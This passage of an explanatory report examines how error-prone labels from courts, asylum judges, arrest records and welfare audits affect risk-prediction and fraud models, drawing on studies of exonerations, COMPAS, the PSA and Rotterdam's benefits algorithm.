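The assumption about people who leave death row is doubtful. Judges and governors who suspect that a prisoner is innocent may commute the sentence, and they try especially hard not to execute such a person. To test how much this matters, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues supposed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that those resentenced to prison would have had twice the average chance. The estimate rose slightly, to 4.4%.

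An exoneration is an official decision, so it can also be wrong. If 10% of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%. Failing to exonerate an innocent prisoner is probably a more common error, but the method assumes that every innocent person who spends 21.4 years under threat of execution is exonerated. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues therefore consider their estimate conservative.

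They also warn against applying the figure to other crimes. Police may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would a burglary, which would make false convictions more common among murders. The figure doesn't apply even to all capital murder convictions, because jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death. The rate of false convictions should therefore be higher among the defendants they spare.

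### DNA from old Virginia cases

Virginia used to destroy most forensic evidence once a case was over. But Mary Jane Burton, a serologist at the state laboratory, and the people she trained attached swabs and cuttings to the paper files. The laboratory assigned evidence to its serologists at random, so the surviving evidence came from a nearly unbiased sample of murder and sexual assault convictions from 1973 to 1987. The state later tested this evidence whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent.

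*Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017) reports that 231 of 430 convictions involving a sexual assault gave a usable DNA result. In 29 of those 231 (12.6%), the result would support a claim of wrongful conviction. Weighting the usable cases to resemble all 430 reduced the estimate to 11.6%.

The absence of a man's DNA does not prove that he is innocent. Walsh and colleagues visited or wrote to 56 courthouses for the original files, which convinced them that the DNA did not support exoneration in 14 cases where they had earlier thought it did. In one, a co-defendant had testified that both men took part in the rape, the defendant had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had said that he might have been impotent at the time. No case moved in the other direction. Because some rightful convictions may remain among the 29, the researchers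 call their estimate an upper bound. The data also include five exonerations that preceded and inspired the project. Without them, the 12.6% could fall to 10.6%.

The upper bound applies only to mistakes about who committed the crime. If the dispute at trial was about consent, the defendant's DNA would match whether or not he was guilty, and the researchers would have counted the result as support for the conviction.

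These verdicts also predate DNA testing. Police now test DNA routinely before trial, which prevents many of the same mistakes. A model trained on rape convictions from 1980 would therefore learn from labels with a different error rate than labels from 2026.

### Which false convictions come to light

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, tries to list every known exoneration since 1989. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 3,646 up to the end of 2024. By April 2026, the Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest first count in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to an extract in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026). The count for a given year usually rises as the Registry learns of more cases.

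Exoneration totals depend heavily on who investigates past convictions. Innocence organizations or prosecutors' own review units took part in 63% of the exonerations in 2024, and all 15 in Pennsylvania came from Philadelphia. Murder accounts for 39% of the cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, partly because people put more effort into cases with long sentences. Ordinary American appeals seldom find factual mistakes because they generally deal with errors of procedure, as *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains.

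Minor cases usually go unexamined. A rare exception is Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, where the laboratory kept testing suspected drugs after defendants had pleaded guilty. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) reports that in scores of cases the substance was not an illegal drug, and that 157 people were exonerated. Most of the mistakes began with defective field tests. A county that used the same field tests but cancelled the laboratory work after a plea would have had similar false convictions, but its records would not show them. The 157 cases don't give an error rate, because calculating one would also require the number of guilty pleas in which the laboratory tested the drugs.

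Courts sometimes convict people of crimes that never happened, as they had in 31 of the 97 exonerations from 2025. For example, a suicide can look like a murder.

Black people make up 13.6% of the US population but 53% of the first 3,200 people in the National Registry of Exonerations. For anyone using convictions as labels, comparing convicted people with each other is more informative. Gross, Possley and colleagues estimate that Black prisoners serving time for sexual assault are more than three times as likely to be innocent as white prisoners serving time for the same crime. They also estimate that Black people convicted of murder are about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder.

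Those ratios are accurate only if wrongly convicted people of each race are exonerated about equally often. Review units in big cities may find more Black exonerees because of where they work. But Black exonerees spent about three years longer in prison than white exonerees for murder and more than four years longer for sexual assault, which suggests that their cases were harder to overturn. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but some of its causes are known. White witnesses often misidentify Black strangers, and police stop and search Black people more often for drugs, which exposes more innocent Black people to faulty field tests or planted evidence.

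The Registry also lists what went wrong in each case. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* counts perjury or a false accusation in 64.7% of American exonerations, a mistaken identification in 27.1% and a false confession in 12.7%. A developer can't work out from these shares how risky each kind of evidence is without knowing how often the same things happened in correct convictions.

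### What agreement between judges and juries implies

The truth is unknown in most trials, but comparing verdicts with a second opinion can still tell us something about accuracy. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 jury trials they had presided over. The National Center for State Courts ran a similar study in 2000 and 2001, covering 290 trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues found essentially the same rate of agreement in the newer trials as Kalven and Zeisel had found almost 50 years earlier.

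| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Four jurisdictions, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Excluding hung juries, the judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older trials and 77% of the newer ones. Since both convict most of the time, they would have agreed in 62% of trials even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

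*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) uses these rates to estimate how often juries are right. If a judge and jury disagree, one of them must be wrong. In 100 of the newer trials they would disagree 23 times, so they would make 23 wrong decisions between them, plus two more for every case in which both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and never wrong together, each is wrong 11.5 times and right 88.5% of the time. If they are instead wrong together in 10 cases, each is right 78.5% of the time.

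The agreement rate doesn't reveal how often they are wrong together, so an estimate needs an assumption. Suppose a judge and jury each have probability p of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting the agreement rate to 76.9%, the figure for the newer trials, gives p = 87%. The older trials give 89%. A value of 13% would fit the newer trials equally well, because two people who are usually wrong also usually agree. Spencer chooses the higher solution, knowing that it may overstate accuracy.

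The 87% figure is an upper limit on jury accuracy if judges are, on average, at least as accurate as juries and if their mistakes are independent or tend to coincide. It is plausible that their mistakes coincide, because the judge and jury hear the same witnesses and a convincing liar can fool both. Farrell and Givelber, using data from the same four jurisdictions, found that factors outside the law affected the decisions of judges as well as juries. The assumption that judges are at least as accurate as juries is less secure. If juries were always right, the same agreement rate would mean judges had been wrong in all 23 disputed cases.

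Spencer's ceiling on accuracy holds whether "accurate" means legally correct or factually true. But a judge and jury who follow the same high standard of proof will often acquit the same guilty people. If "accurate" means factually true, these acquittals are errors that both make, so actual accuracy is below the ceiling.

To estimate false convictions and false acquittals separately, Spencer added the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was and treated each defendant's true guilt as a hidden variable. The main results imply that 72 of every 100 defendants were guilty, and that juries acquitted about 10 of those 72 and convicted about 7 of the other 28. About 10% of convictions and 32% of acquittals would then be wrong, with standard errors of 3 and 9 percentage points.

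The result depends on the statistical model. One variant, which Spencer did not find satisfactory, estimates that 1% of convictions and 55% of acquittals were wrong. The main model assumes that, among cases with equally strong evidence and the same actual guilt or innocence, the judge's verdict does not help predict the jury's. Strong but misleading evidence would violate that assumption. The four places were also not a representative sample, and the National Center had chosen two of them because their juries often failed to reach a verdict.

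### Asylum judges in the same building

Immigration judges in the United States decide whether people who fear persecution can stay, and many handle hundreds of claims. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chance of winning depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. According to the study, the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the claim to a judge.

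TRAC, a research centre that obtains court records through freedom of information requests, publishes each immigration judge's record on asylum claims. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers about six years of decisions. In San Francisco, the most generous judge granted 97.1% of claims and the strictest granted 4.8%. In New York City, grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

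If two judges receive similar claims, a gap like this sets a minimum for their errors. Suppose half of the applicants in San Francisco deserved asylum. The generous judge must then have wrongly granted at least 47% of claims, and the strict one must have wrongly denied at least 45%. If 90% deserved it, those minimums become 7% and 85%. They add up to 92% for any share of deserving applicants between the two judges' grant rates, so on average the judges were wrong at least 46% of the time. The calculation doesn't show which judge made more mistakes or which claims they got wrong.

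These two judges are the extremes of one court, so the typical gap is smaller. The claims they heard may also have differed. TRAC warns that a judge's rate reflects the applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether the government is detaining them, as well as changes in policy. A judge who sat mainly in 2025 decided claims under different conditions from one who left in 2022. The argument also depends on each claim having one correct answer. If the law leaves some claims to the judge's discretion, as Hart thought it sometimes does, a grant and a denial could both be lawful.

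A smaller gap between judges wouldn't prove they had become more accurate. Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Two judges who each deny 94% of the same claims can disagree on at most 12% of them, however many of their decisions are wrong.

Part of the change came from replacing the judges. In fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or were fired, equal to about 38% of the number employed beforehand. But among 130 judges who decided claims throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also denied a larger share at the end than at the start. Changes in policy and in the mix of applicants may explain some of this. If they don't explain all of it, the judges were wrong more often either at the start or at the end, but the records don't show which.

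### Appeals and reviews in benefit cases

Differences between officials' decisions are an old problem in government agencies, and Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* treats the asylum findings as another example. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, pressure to clear a backlog may widen these differences, as it has in other administrative courts.

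People who are denied disability or veterans' benefits can usually appeal, but the share of appeals that succeed is not the agency's error rate, because it leaves out denials that nobody appealed. Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. Half of the appeals succeeded, but if the appeal decisions were all correct, anywhere from 100 to 900 of the original denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 800 unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong claims may be more likely to appeal, while people who are very ill or have no help may give up.

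Some successful appeals don't reveal a mistake. A claimant's back injury may have got worse since the first decision, or a new medical report may have arrived. Appeals also don't measure how many approvals were wrong, because claimants have no reason to challenge an approval.

Agencies can also have staff review a random sample of decisions. This avoids the bias that comes from only some people appealing, but a reviewer who reads only the original file will probably repeat any mistake caused by missing evidence. Reviewers who know the first decision may also defer to it, which is one reason to have a second official decide the case without seeing the first decision.

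### Random and patterned errors in the labels

Randomly assigning asylum judges comes closest to producing label noise. A model trained on the files alone will learn the average of the judges' decisions, which may be wrong. If the two San Francisco judges each decided 50 of 100 identical claims, the model would give each claim a score of about 51%, even if all 100 applicants deserved asylum. Including the judge's name would improve the model's predictions of decisions, but wouldn't help it identify who deserves asylum.

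Some courtroom errors probably fall mostly in close cases. In part of Kalven and Zeisel's data, judge and jury agreed in 91% of the cases where the judge thought the evidence was clear and in 59% of the close ones. That is roughly the pattern under which Menon and colleagues proved that wrong labels can still leave cases in the correct order. However, when judge and jury disagreed, it was usually the jury that acquitted. The disagreements also wouldn't include errors that judge and jury shared in apparently clear cases, such as when a confident witness misled them both.

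The exoneration data suggest that some mistakes depend on the defendant's race and the type of case. If Black men in prison for sexual assault are three times as likely to be innocent as white men imprisoned for the same crime, a model trained on these convictions will overstate guilt most for the men witnesses most often misidentify. Asylum denials may be similarly biased against people without lawyers, although some of the difference in outcomes could arise because lawyers choose stronger claims.

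Converting a model's scores into probabilities of guilt requires knowing how often courts convict innocent defendants and how often they acquit guilty ones, and the evidence is too weak to establish these rates. Suppose a model gives a defendant a 50% chance of conviction by a jury. Under Spencer's main estimates, in which juries convict 25% of innocent defendants and 86% of guilty ones, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 41%, but under the variant that Spencer set aside, it is 59%. Both calculations also assume that the error rates are the same for every defendant.

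False acquittals are especially hard to count. An American prosecutor normally can't retry someone a jury has acquitted, so there is little reason to reopen the file and no official process comparable to exoneration. Researchers on the Virginia project excluded five cases that had ended in an acquittal or a dismissal because the study was about convictions.

Wrongful denials of asylum or benefits also leave few traces. Someone who loses an asylum case may face persecution abroad, where no American court will record it. If a disabled person stops applying after a wrongful denial, the last label in the agency's files is still "denied".

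## Recidivism prediction: rearrest in place of reoffending

Recidivism means committing another crime after an arrest or conviction. Courts, prisons and probation services use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and consult the scores when deciding on bail, supervision, parole and sometimes sentencing. Because the authorities learn of only some crimes, developers build and test the tools on new arrests, convictions or returns to prison.

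One of the most widely used American tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for pretrial release decisions. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, which helps courts adopt the tool, researchers built it on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Four states use it statewide, and courts carry out hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The PSA separately predicts a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offence.

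The scoring is public and simple enough to do by hand. In the score for predicting a new arrest, being 22 or younger adds two points, a pending charge adds three, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds one. A 21-year-old with all three gets 6 of a possible 13 points, which puts them in the fourth of six risk groups. The developers chose these factors because they predicted arrests in past cases.

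The definition of a new arrest varies from place to place. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) tested the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, and counted new jail bookings. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) counted any new arrest or criminal charge in New Mexico, where 12 of 13 judicial districts now use the tool. Someone charged without being booked into jail would therefore count as a reoffender in the New Mexico study but not in the Oregon one. In the New Mexico data, about 8% of people in the lowest risk group and 40% in the highest had a new arrest or charge. Neither study could measure how many people had committed crimes without getting caught. The New Mexico study also could not compare racial groups, because race was missing for 64.6% of its sample.

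Even the label for missing court depends on an official's decision. In Multnomah County, an absence counts only if the court issues a bench warrant for it. The PSA predicted these warrants less well in felony cases than in misdemeanour cases, which Lovins and Magnuson attribute partly to courts' tolerance of absences in felony cases.

Other countries use similar tools, such as Britain's Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which predicts new convictions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) puts the best accuracy for predicting re-arrest within a year or two at just under 70%, and lists the use of arrest as a stand-in for offending among the tools' drawbacks. Agencies are still adopting new ones. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that Michigan planned to start testing, on 1 December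 2026, a tool that predicts violence inside its prisons.

COMPAS, the tool behind the Broward County data, is the best known because of a dispute about race. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared COMPAS scores with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were re-arrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at about the same rate, a property called *calibration*. Mathematicians then showed that when re-arrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can both be calibrated and make each kind of error equally often in both groups.

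Both sides treated rearrest as if it were reoffending. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues later warned that data sets of this kind, which researchers routinely use to compare algorithms, contain many measurement biases and errors.

### Arrest rates for violent crimes

The evidence that arrests misrepresent offending is strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Many researchers therefore prefer to test prediction tools on arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion over whom to arrest.

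*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether arrests for violent crime are a reliable measure of who commits it. The study used records of about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The records include incidents that never led to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police arrested the offender.

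| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders. This is the opposite of the pattern for drug crimes.

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but across the two areas combined, the arrest rate was 15 percentage points higher for white offenders. Memphis accounted for half of all simple assaults by Black offenders in Tennessee but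 only 5% of those by white offenders. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, especially less serious ones. Residents who distrust the police, often because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The researchers cannot tell how much each contributes, because the data don't record how hard officers investigated or, in most cases, whether witnesses cooperated.

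Some differences remained within individual police agencies, so the researchers tried to separate the effect of race from other features of each incident, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. The effect they found varied with the victim's race. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. A single figure for the effect of race would therefore depend on which incidents a researcher included.

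The study's limits matter for anyone using arrests as labels. It covers only crimes that police knew about, and its data don't show which arrests were wrongful. Some agencies may not have reported incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Most Hispanic offenders also appear in the data as white.

Differences between places and offences could distort risk scores even if race had no effect. Memphis and Nashville have different detection rates, like the two districts in the earlier hypothetical example. Leaving the city out of the model would not fully solve the problem, because the model would still associate lower risk with characteristics that are more common among defendants in Memphis.

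The type of crime also affects the chance of arrest. In an analysis by Fogliato and colleagues that included incidents with several victims or offenders, police made an arrest in 24% of reported rapes and 50% of reported aggravated assaults. If one man has a 20% chance of committing another rape and a second man has a 20% chance of committing another aggravated assault, their chances of rearrest are about 5% and 10%, assuming someone reports the crime. A tool trained on rearrest would rate the first man's risk as about half the second's.

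### How few hidden offences can overturn a finding of fairness

Nobody knows how many people in the Broward County data reoffended without being caught. In their 2020 paper on biased labels, Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many of these "hidden recidivists" it would take to change a conclusion about COMPAS.

The analysis starts with the simplifying assumptions that police never arrest an innocent person and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Among all white defendants, a share α reoffended without being arrested. The second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because α can also stand for the *extra* hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

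In an example with 1,000 white defendants, police re-arrested 390, which is close to the real rate. COMPAS rated 203 of those 390 as higher risk, along with 140 of the 610 whom police did not re-arrest. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating, here 140/610, or 23%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating, here 187/390, or 48%.

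If α is 12%, white defendants' true reoffending rate equals the rate recorded for Black defendants, and 120 of the 610 supposed non-reoffenders did reoffend. How the error rates change depends on how COMPAS had rated those 120 people, which nobody can observe.

| COMPAS ratings of the 120 hidden reoffenders | White false positive rate | White false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All low risk | 29% | 60% |
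| Same mix as known reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| All higher risk | 4% | 37% |

Among white defendants, p is the share whom COMPAS rated higher risk and police did not re-arrest, and r is the share whom it rated low risk and police did not re-arrest. If α is no larger than p or r, the true false positive rate lies between (p − α)/(p + r − α) and p/(p + r − α). With p = 0.14, r = 0.47 and α = 0.12, these bounds are the 4% and 29% in the table.

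The corresponding rates for Black defendants were 45% and 28%, so neither gap closes in any of these cases. The calculation makes reoffending rates equal, which undermines the argument that different rates alone caused the gaps. For most possible ratings of the hidden reoffenders, the gaps are wider than Angwin and colleagues found. The gap in false positives would narrow only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as higher risk, and the gap in false negatives only if it had rated more than 52% that way. The two gaps therefore cannot both narrow.

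Fogliato and colleagues also examined calibration, the property that defenders of COMPAS had emphasised. On the recorded arrests, a standard statistical test found no significant racial difference in re-arrest rates among people with the same score. The researchers then found that 20 hidden white reoffenders, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, could be enough to make COMPAS fail the test, if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. At that score, the re-arrest rates of white and Black defendants already differed noticeably, so a few more white reoffenders were enough to change the test's result.

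The hidden reoffenders are unlikely to all have the same score. When the researchers assumed that at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden, they needed 30 people, spread over scores 6 to 8. In a different test of calibration, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail at 7% however they were distributed. These figures show that the finding of fairness was fragile, but not that COMPAS was unfair, because the true number of hidden reoffenders remains unknown.

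The same method can also show that an apparent bias may not be real. The researchers used sentencing records from Pennsylvania to build a risk score that seemed to overestimate the danger from white offenders. But if just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. In that case, adjusting it to match the arrest records would have introduced a bias against Black offenders.

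*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and states that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, though not as a measure of re-arrest. That is plausible for drug crimes. For robbery and assault, the 2021 figures suggest that Black offenders may escape arrest more often than white offenders. Re-arrest labels would then understate Black offenders' reoffending relative to that of white offenders. The overall direction of the error depends on which crimes the label counts and where they happened.

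### Estimating the offences that nobody recorded

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the number of hidden offences. They sampled 10,000 people from criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores on four tools: the PSA's scales for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, Virginia's pretrial tool (VPRAI) and the third version of Britain's OGRS.

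The first comparison was between people of the same sex and age band with similar arrest records. Black people scored slightly higher than white people on all four tools, by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. By this standard, the tools' scores looked nearly free of racial disparity.

Next they estimated how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest, by age, sex and race. They used a national survey that asks people about their own behaviour for drug offences and drunk driving, and the national survey of victims for violent and property crimes. Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate estimates the number of offences. If a group had 50 arrests for an offence with a 5% arrest rate, its members committed about 1,000 offences of that kind, 950 of which went unrecorded.

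The researchers then assigned the unrecorded offences at random to people in the group, giving more to those with arrests for the same kind of crime. Finally, they repeated the comparison, matching people on their total offences instead of their arrests.

| Tool | Black–white gap, similar arrests | Black–white gap, similar estimated offences | Hispanic–white gap, similar arrests | Hispanic–white gap, similar estimated offences |
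|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| OGRS | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each tool's range. The gaps between Black and white people grew because people with equal arrest records can have committed different amounts of crime. Suppose police arrest one man for 10% of his drug offences and another for 20%. If each has two arrests, the first has committed about 20 offences and the second about 10. If each has committed 20 offences, the first has about two arrests and the second about four, so the second man's score will usually be higher.

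The effect was larger for men. On the PSA's scale for any new arrest, the Black–white gap grew by 8.3 points among men under 30 and by 1.7 points among women under 30. The increase for women was smaller than its margin of error.

The Hispanic figures are much weaker evidence. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for white people for all offenses except drugs and drunk driving. The results also changed considerably under other assumptions. Missing data may therefore explain why no growing gap appeared.

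The Black–white results held up better when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions, but the results still depend on national arrest rates that may not fit Harris County. The main estimates also assign all of a group's unrecorded offences to people who already have an arrest record. People whom police have never arrested must have committed some of those offences, and such people are probably more common among white offenders. When the researchers tried to allow for this, the gaps became slightly smaller.

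The study shows that Black people probably get higher scores than white people with similar criminal pasts. Their scores may not overstate their future offending by the same amount, because two people with the same past can differ in their chance of reoffending.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They found that most tests of algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased record of offending, which is a well-established weakness. They describe several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a tool, but report that little research has tried to measure how much bias results, so the size of the error in any particular tool is not well established.

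### The defence of arrest labels

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp have made one of the most careful cases for arrest data, using the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). US federal probation officers use this tool to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social ties, substance abuse and attitudes.

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, paired each Black offender with a white offender of the same age, sex and offence type, and followed about 33,000 people for at least a year. Police rearrested 31% of the Black offenders and 24% of the white offenders. For violent crimes, the rates were 9% and 6%. At any given risk score, Black and white offenders were almost equally likely to be rearrested, though the tool modestly overestimated violent arrests among white offenders.

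It also ranked people fairly well within each group. In random pairs of Black offenders, where police later arrested one for violence but not the other, the arrested offender had the higher score 72% of the time. For white offenders the figure was 75%. Statisticians call this measure the AUC, and random guessing would score 50%.

Skeem and Lowenkamp give several reasons to trust arrest data, especially for violent crime. Victims describe about 60% of robbers as Black, which is close to the share in arrest records. Surveys of self-reported offences show similar racial differences, especially for serious violence. Re-arrest also becomes less likely after changes that should reduce crime, such as finding work or overcoming an addiction, which suggests that arrests track behaviour.

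This is good evidence that racial differences in violent arrests are not simply created by the police, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate for individuals. Black offenders could make up the same share of arrests as of robberies even if police arrested too few of them in Memphis and too many elsewhere. The match with victim surveys may still be compatible with the lower arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found for Black offenders. Black victims report a larger share of the crimes against them, and this higher reporting rate could offset a lower arrest rate.

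The calibration test has a more basic limitation, because arrests are both part of the criminal history that produces the score and the outcome that the score has to predict. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more past arrests and more future ones, and the tool will pass the test. In the earlier example of two districts where people offended equally often, scores of 6% and 12% would have been perfectly calibrated to arrests.

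Predicting arrests is still defensible for some purposes. A probation service that wants to know how many of its clients will return to jail next year needs a forecast of arrests, whether or not the people arrested are guilty. But a judge deciding whether someone is too dangerous to release needs to know what crimes that person might commit, including those that police would never solve.

### What other labels gain and lose

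Counting every new arrest gives developers the most data and the fastest results. It also counts drug and public-order offences, for which arrests depend most on police activity, including any feedback loop in where officers patrol.

Restricting the label to violent arrests removes most of those offences and focuses on the crimes that judges worry about most. But violent arrests are rare, which makes them hard to predict from a short list of factors. In an earlier study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which Severson and colleagues describe, the PSA's AUC was 0.64 for any new crime and 0.57 for violent crime. Officials in Multnomah County calculated the PSA's warning flag for violence but left it out of their reports to judges because they considered it too unreliable. The PCRA did better, so part of the problem may be reducing the prediction to a yes-or-no flag. A violent-arrest label also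 doesn't remove the large differences between cities or account for the difference in how often police solve rapes and assaults.

Separate tools for separate crimes would avoid that last problem. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this in their 2021 paper and note that tools already exist for predicting violence against intimate partners. But each tool would have fewer cases to learn from, and a label for rape would still miss most rapes.

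Using convictions instead of arrests as labels excludes many mistaken arrests, but it also excludes correct ones. Suppose 40 of 100 released people reoffend, and police arrest 16 of them along with 4 innocent people. Courts then convict 10 of the 16 and 1 of the 4. Switching from arrest to conviction labels raises the share of people labeled as reoffenders who did reoffend from 80% (16 of 20) to 91% (10 of 11), but it also raises the number of reoffenders labeled as law-abiding from 24 to 30. The conviction labels are wrong for 31 people and the arrest labels for 28. A developer who mainly wants to avoid labeling innocent people as criminals may accept the extra errors, but one who wants to estimate how much crime occurs probably should not.

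Conviction labels also take longer to collect, because a case can take years, and they depend on the added decisions of prosecutors, juries and defendants who plead guilty. Zilka and colleagues expect the step from arrest to conviction to introduce its own racial disparities. The exoneration data give this some support, since they suggest that innocent Black people are more likely than innocent white people to be convicted of murder.

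Probation agencies sometimes count *revocations* as well as arrests. A revocation ends someone's supervised release because they broke its conditions, and it can capture crimes that officials handled without a new arrest. But the probation officer who reports the breach may know the person's risk score and watch high scorers more closely, so the score can help cause the outcome it predicted. Skeem and Lowenkamp called a label that combined arrests and revocations potentially the most biased one available, and used it only as an extra check.

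RisCanvi, a tool for prisoners in Catalonia, has a stricter label. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a rule that counts someone as a reoffender if they return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. This leaves out minor offences and most arrests that don't lead to a conviction, and the long period gives courts time to act. It also leaves out any crime that a court punished with a fine or community service. The rule counts detention before trial as well as convictions, so some people labelled as reoffenders may later be acquitted.

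## Fraud and benefit decisions: audits of systems trained on past cases

Unlike a recidivism score, which is a forecast, a benefit fraud score usually concerns something that has already happened, such as whether a parent was at work on a day when she claimed to be at home with a sick child. An agency can therefore check what happened, even for people nobody suspected. The most detailed evidence about such scores comes from investigations by Lighthouse Reports in Rotterdam, Sweden and Amsterdam. The journalists had incomplete information in all three investigations. They had the model in Rotterdam and the results of the checks in Sweden, but they did not have both in either place.

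### Rotterdam's "fraud" label

Rotterdam trained its model on past investigations of 12,707 people, according to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city's later description of those investigations suggests that "fraud" was the wrong name for what the label recorded. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter answering a councillor's questions, the city's executive explained that the model had helped to choose people for a periodic interview, in which an adviser checks whether the benefit still fits the recipient's situation. The executive wrote that these interviews are not a means of detecting fraud and that the breaches they reveal are mostly errors that need correcting. Fraud investigations were a separate procedure, which began with a specific tip or signal and used no algorithm.

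If that is right, the model learned to predict which recipients would have something to correct. The checks could still be harsh. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. It also describes small errors that led to large repayment demands or the end of a benefit.

Many breaches arise because recipients must immediately report even small changes in their lives, through a process many don't understand. People who read Dutch poorly probably make more such mistakes. A model could learn that connection quite accurately, and officials who read its score as a fraud risk would treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty. Julia Dressel, an expert on technology in criminal justice, made this criticism to WIRED.

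Lighthouse Reports tested how the model used such characteristics by changing the same details for everyone in copies of the training data. When the reporters made everyone a woman, the model put 1.25 times as many people above the high-risk threshold as when they made everyone a man. Giving everyone poor Dutch skills instead of good ones multiplied the number by 2.2. Making everyone a migrant mother instead of a single Dutch man multiplied it by more than five.

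These tests show how the model treats a characteristic, but not whether that treatment is right, because the city refused to release the labels. Young people or parents may have had more breaches than others. The training data included so few people under 27 that it could hardly have shown whether they did.

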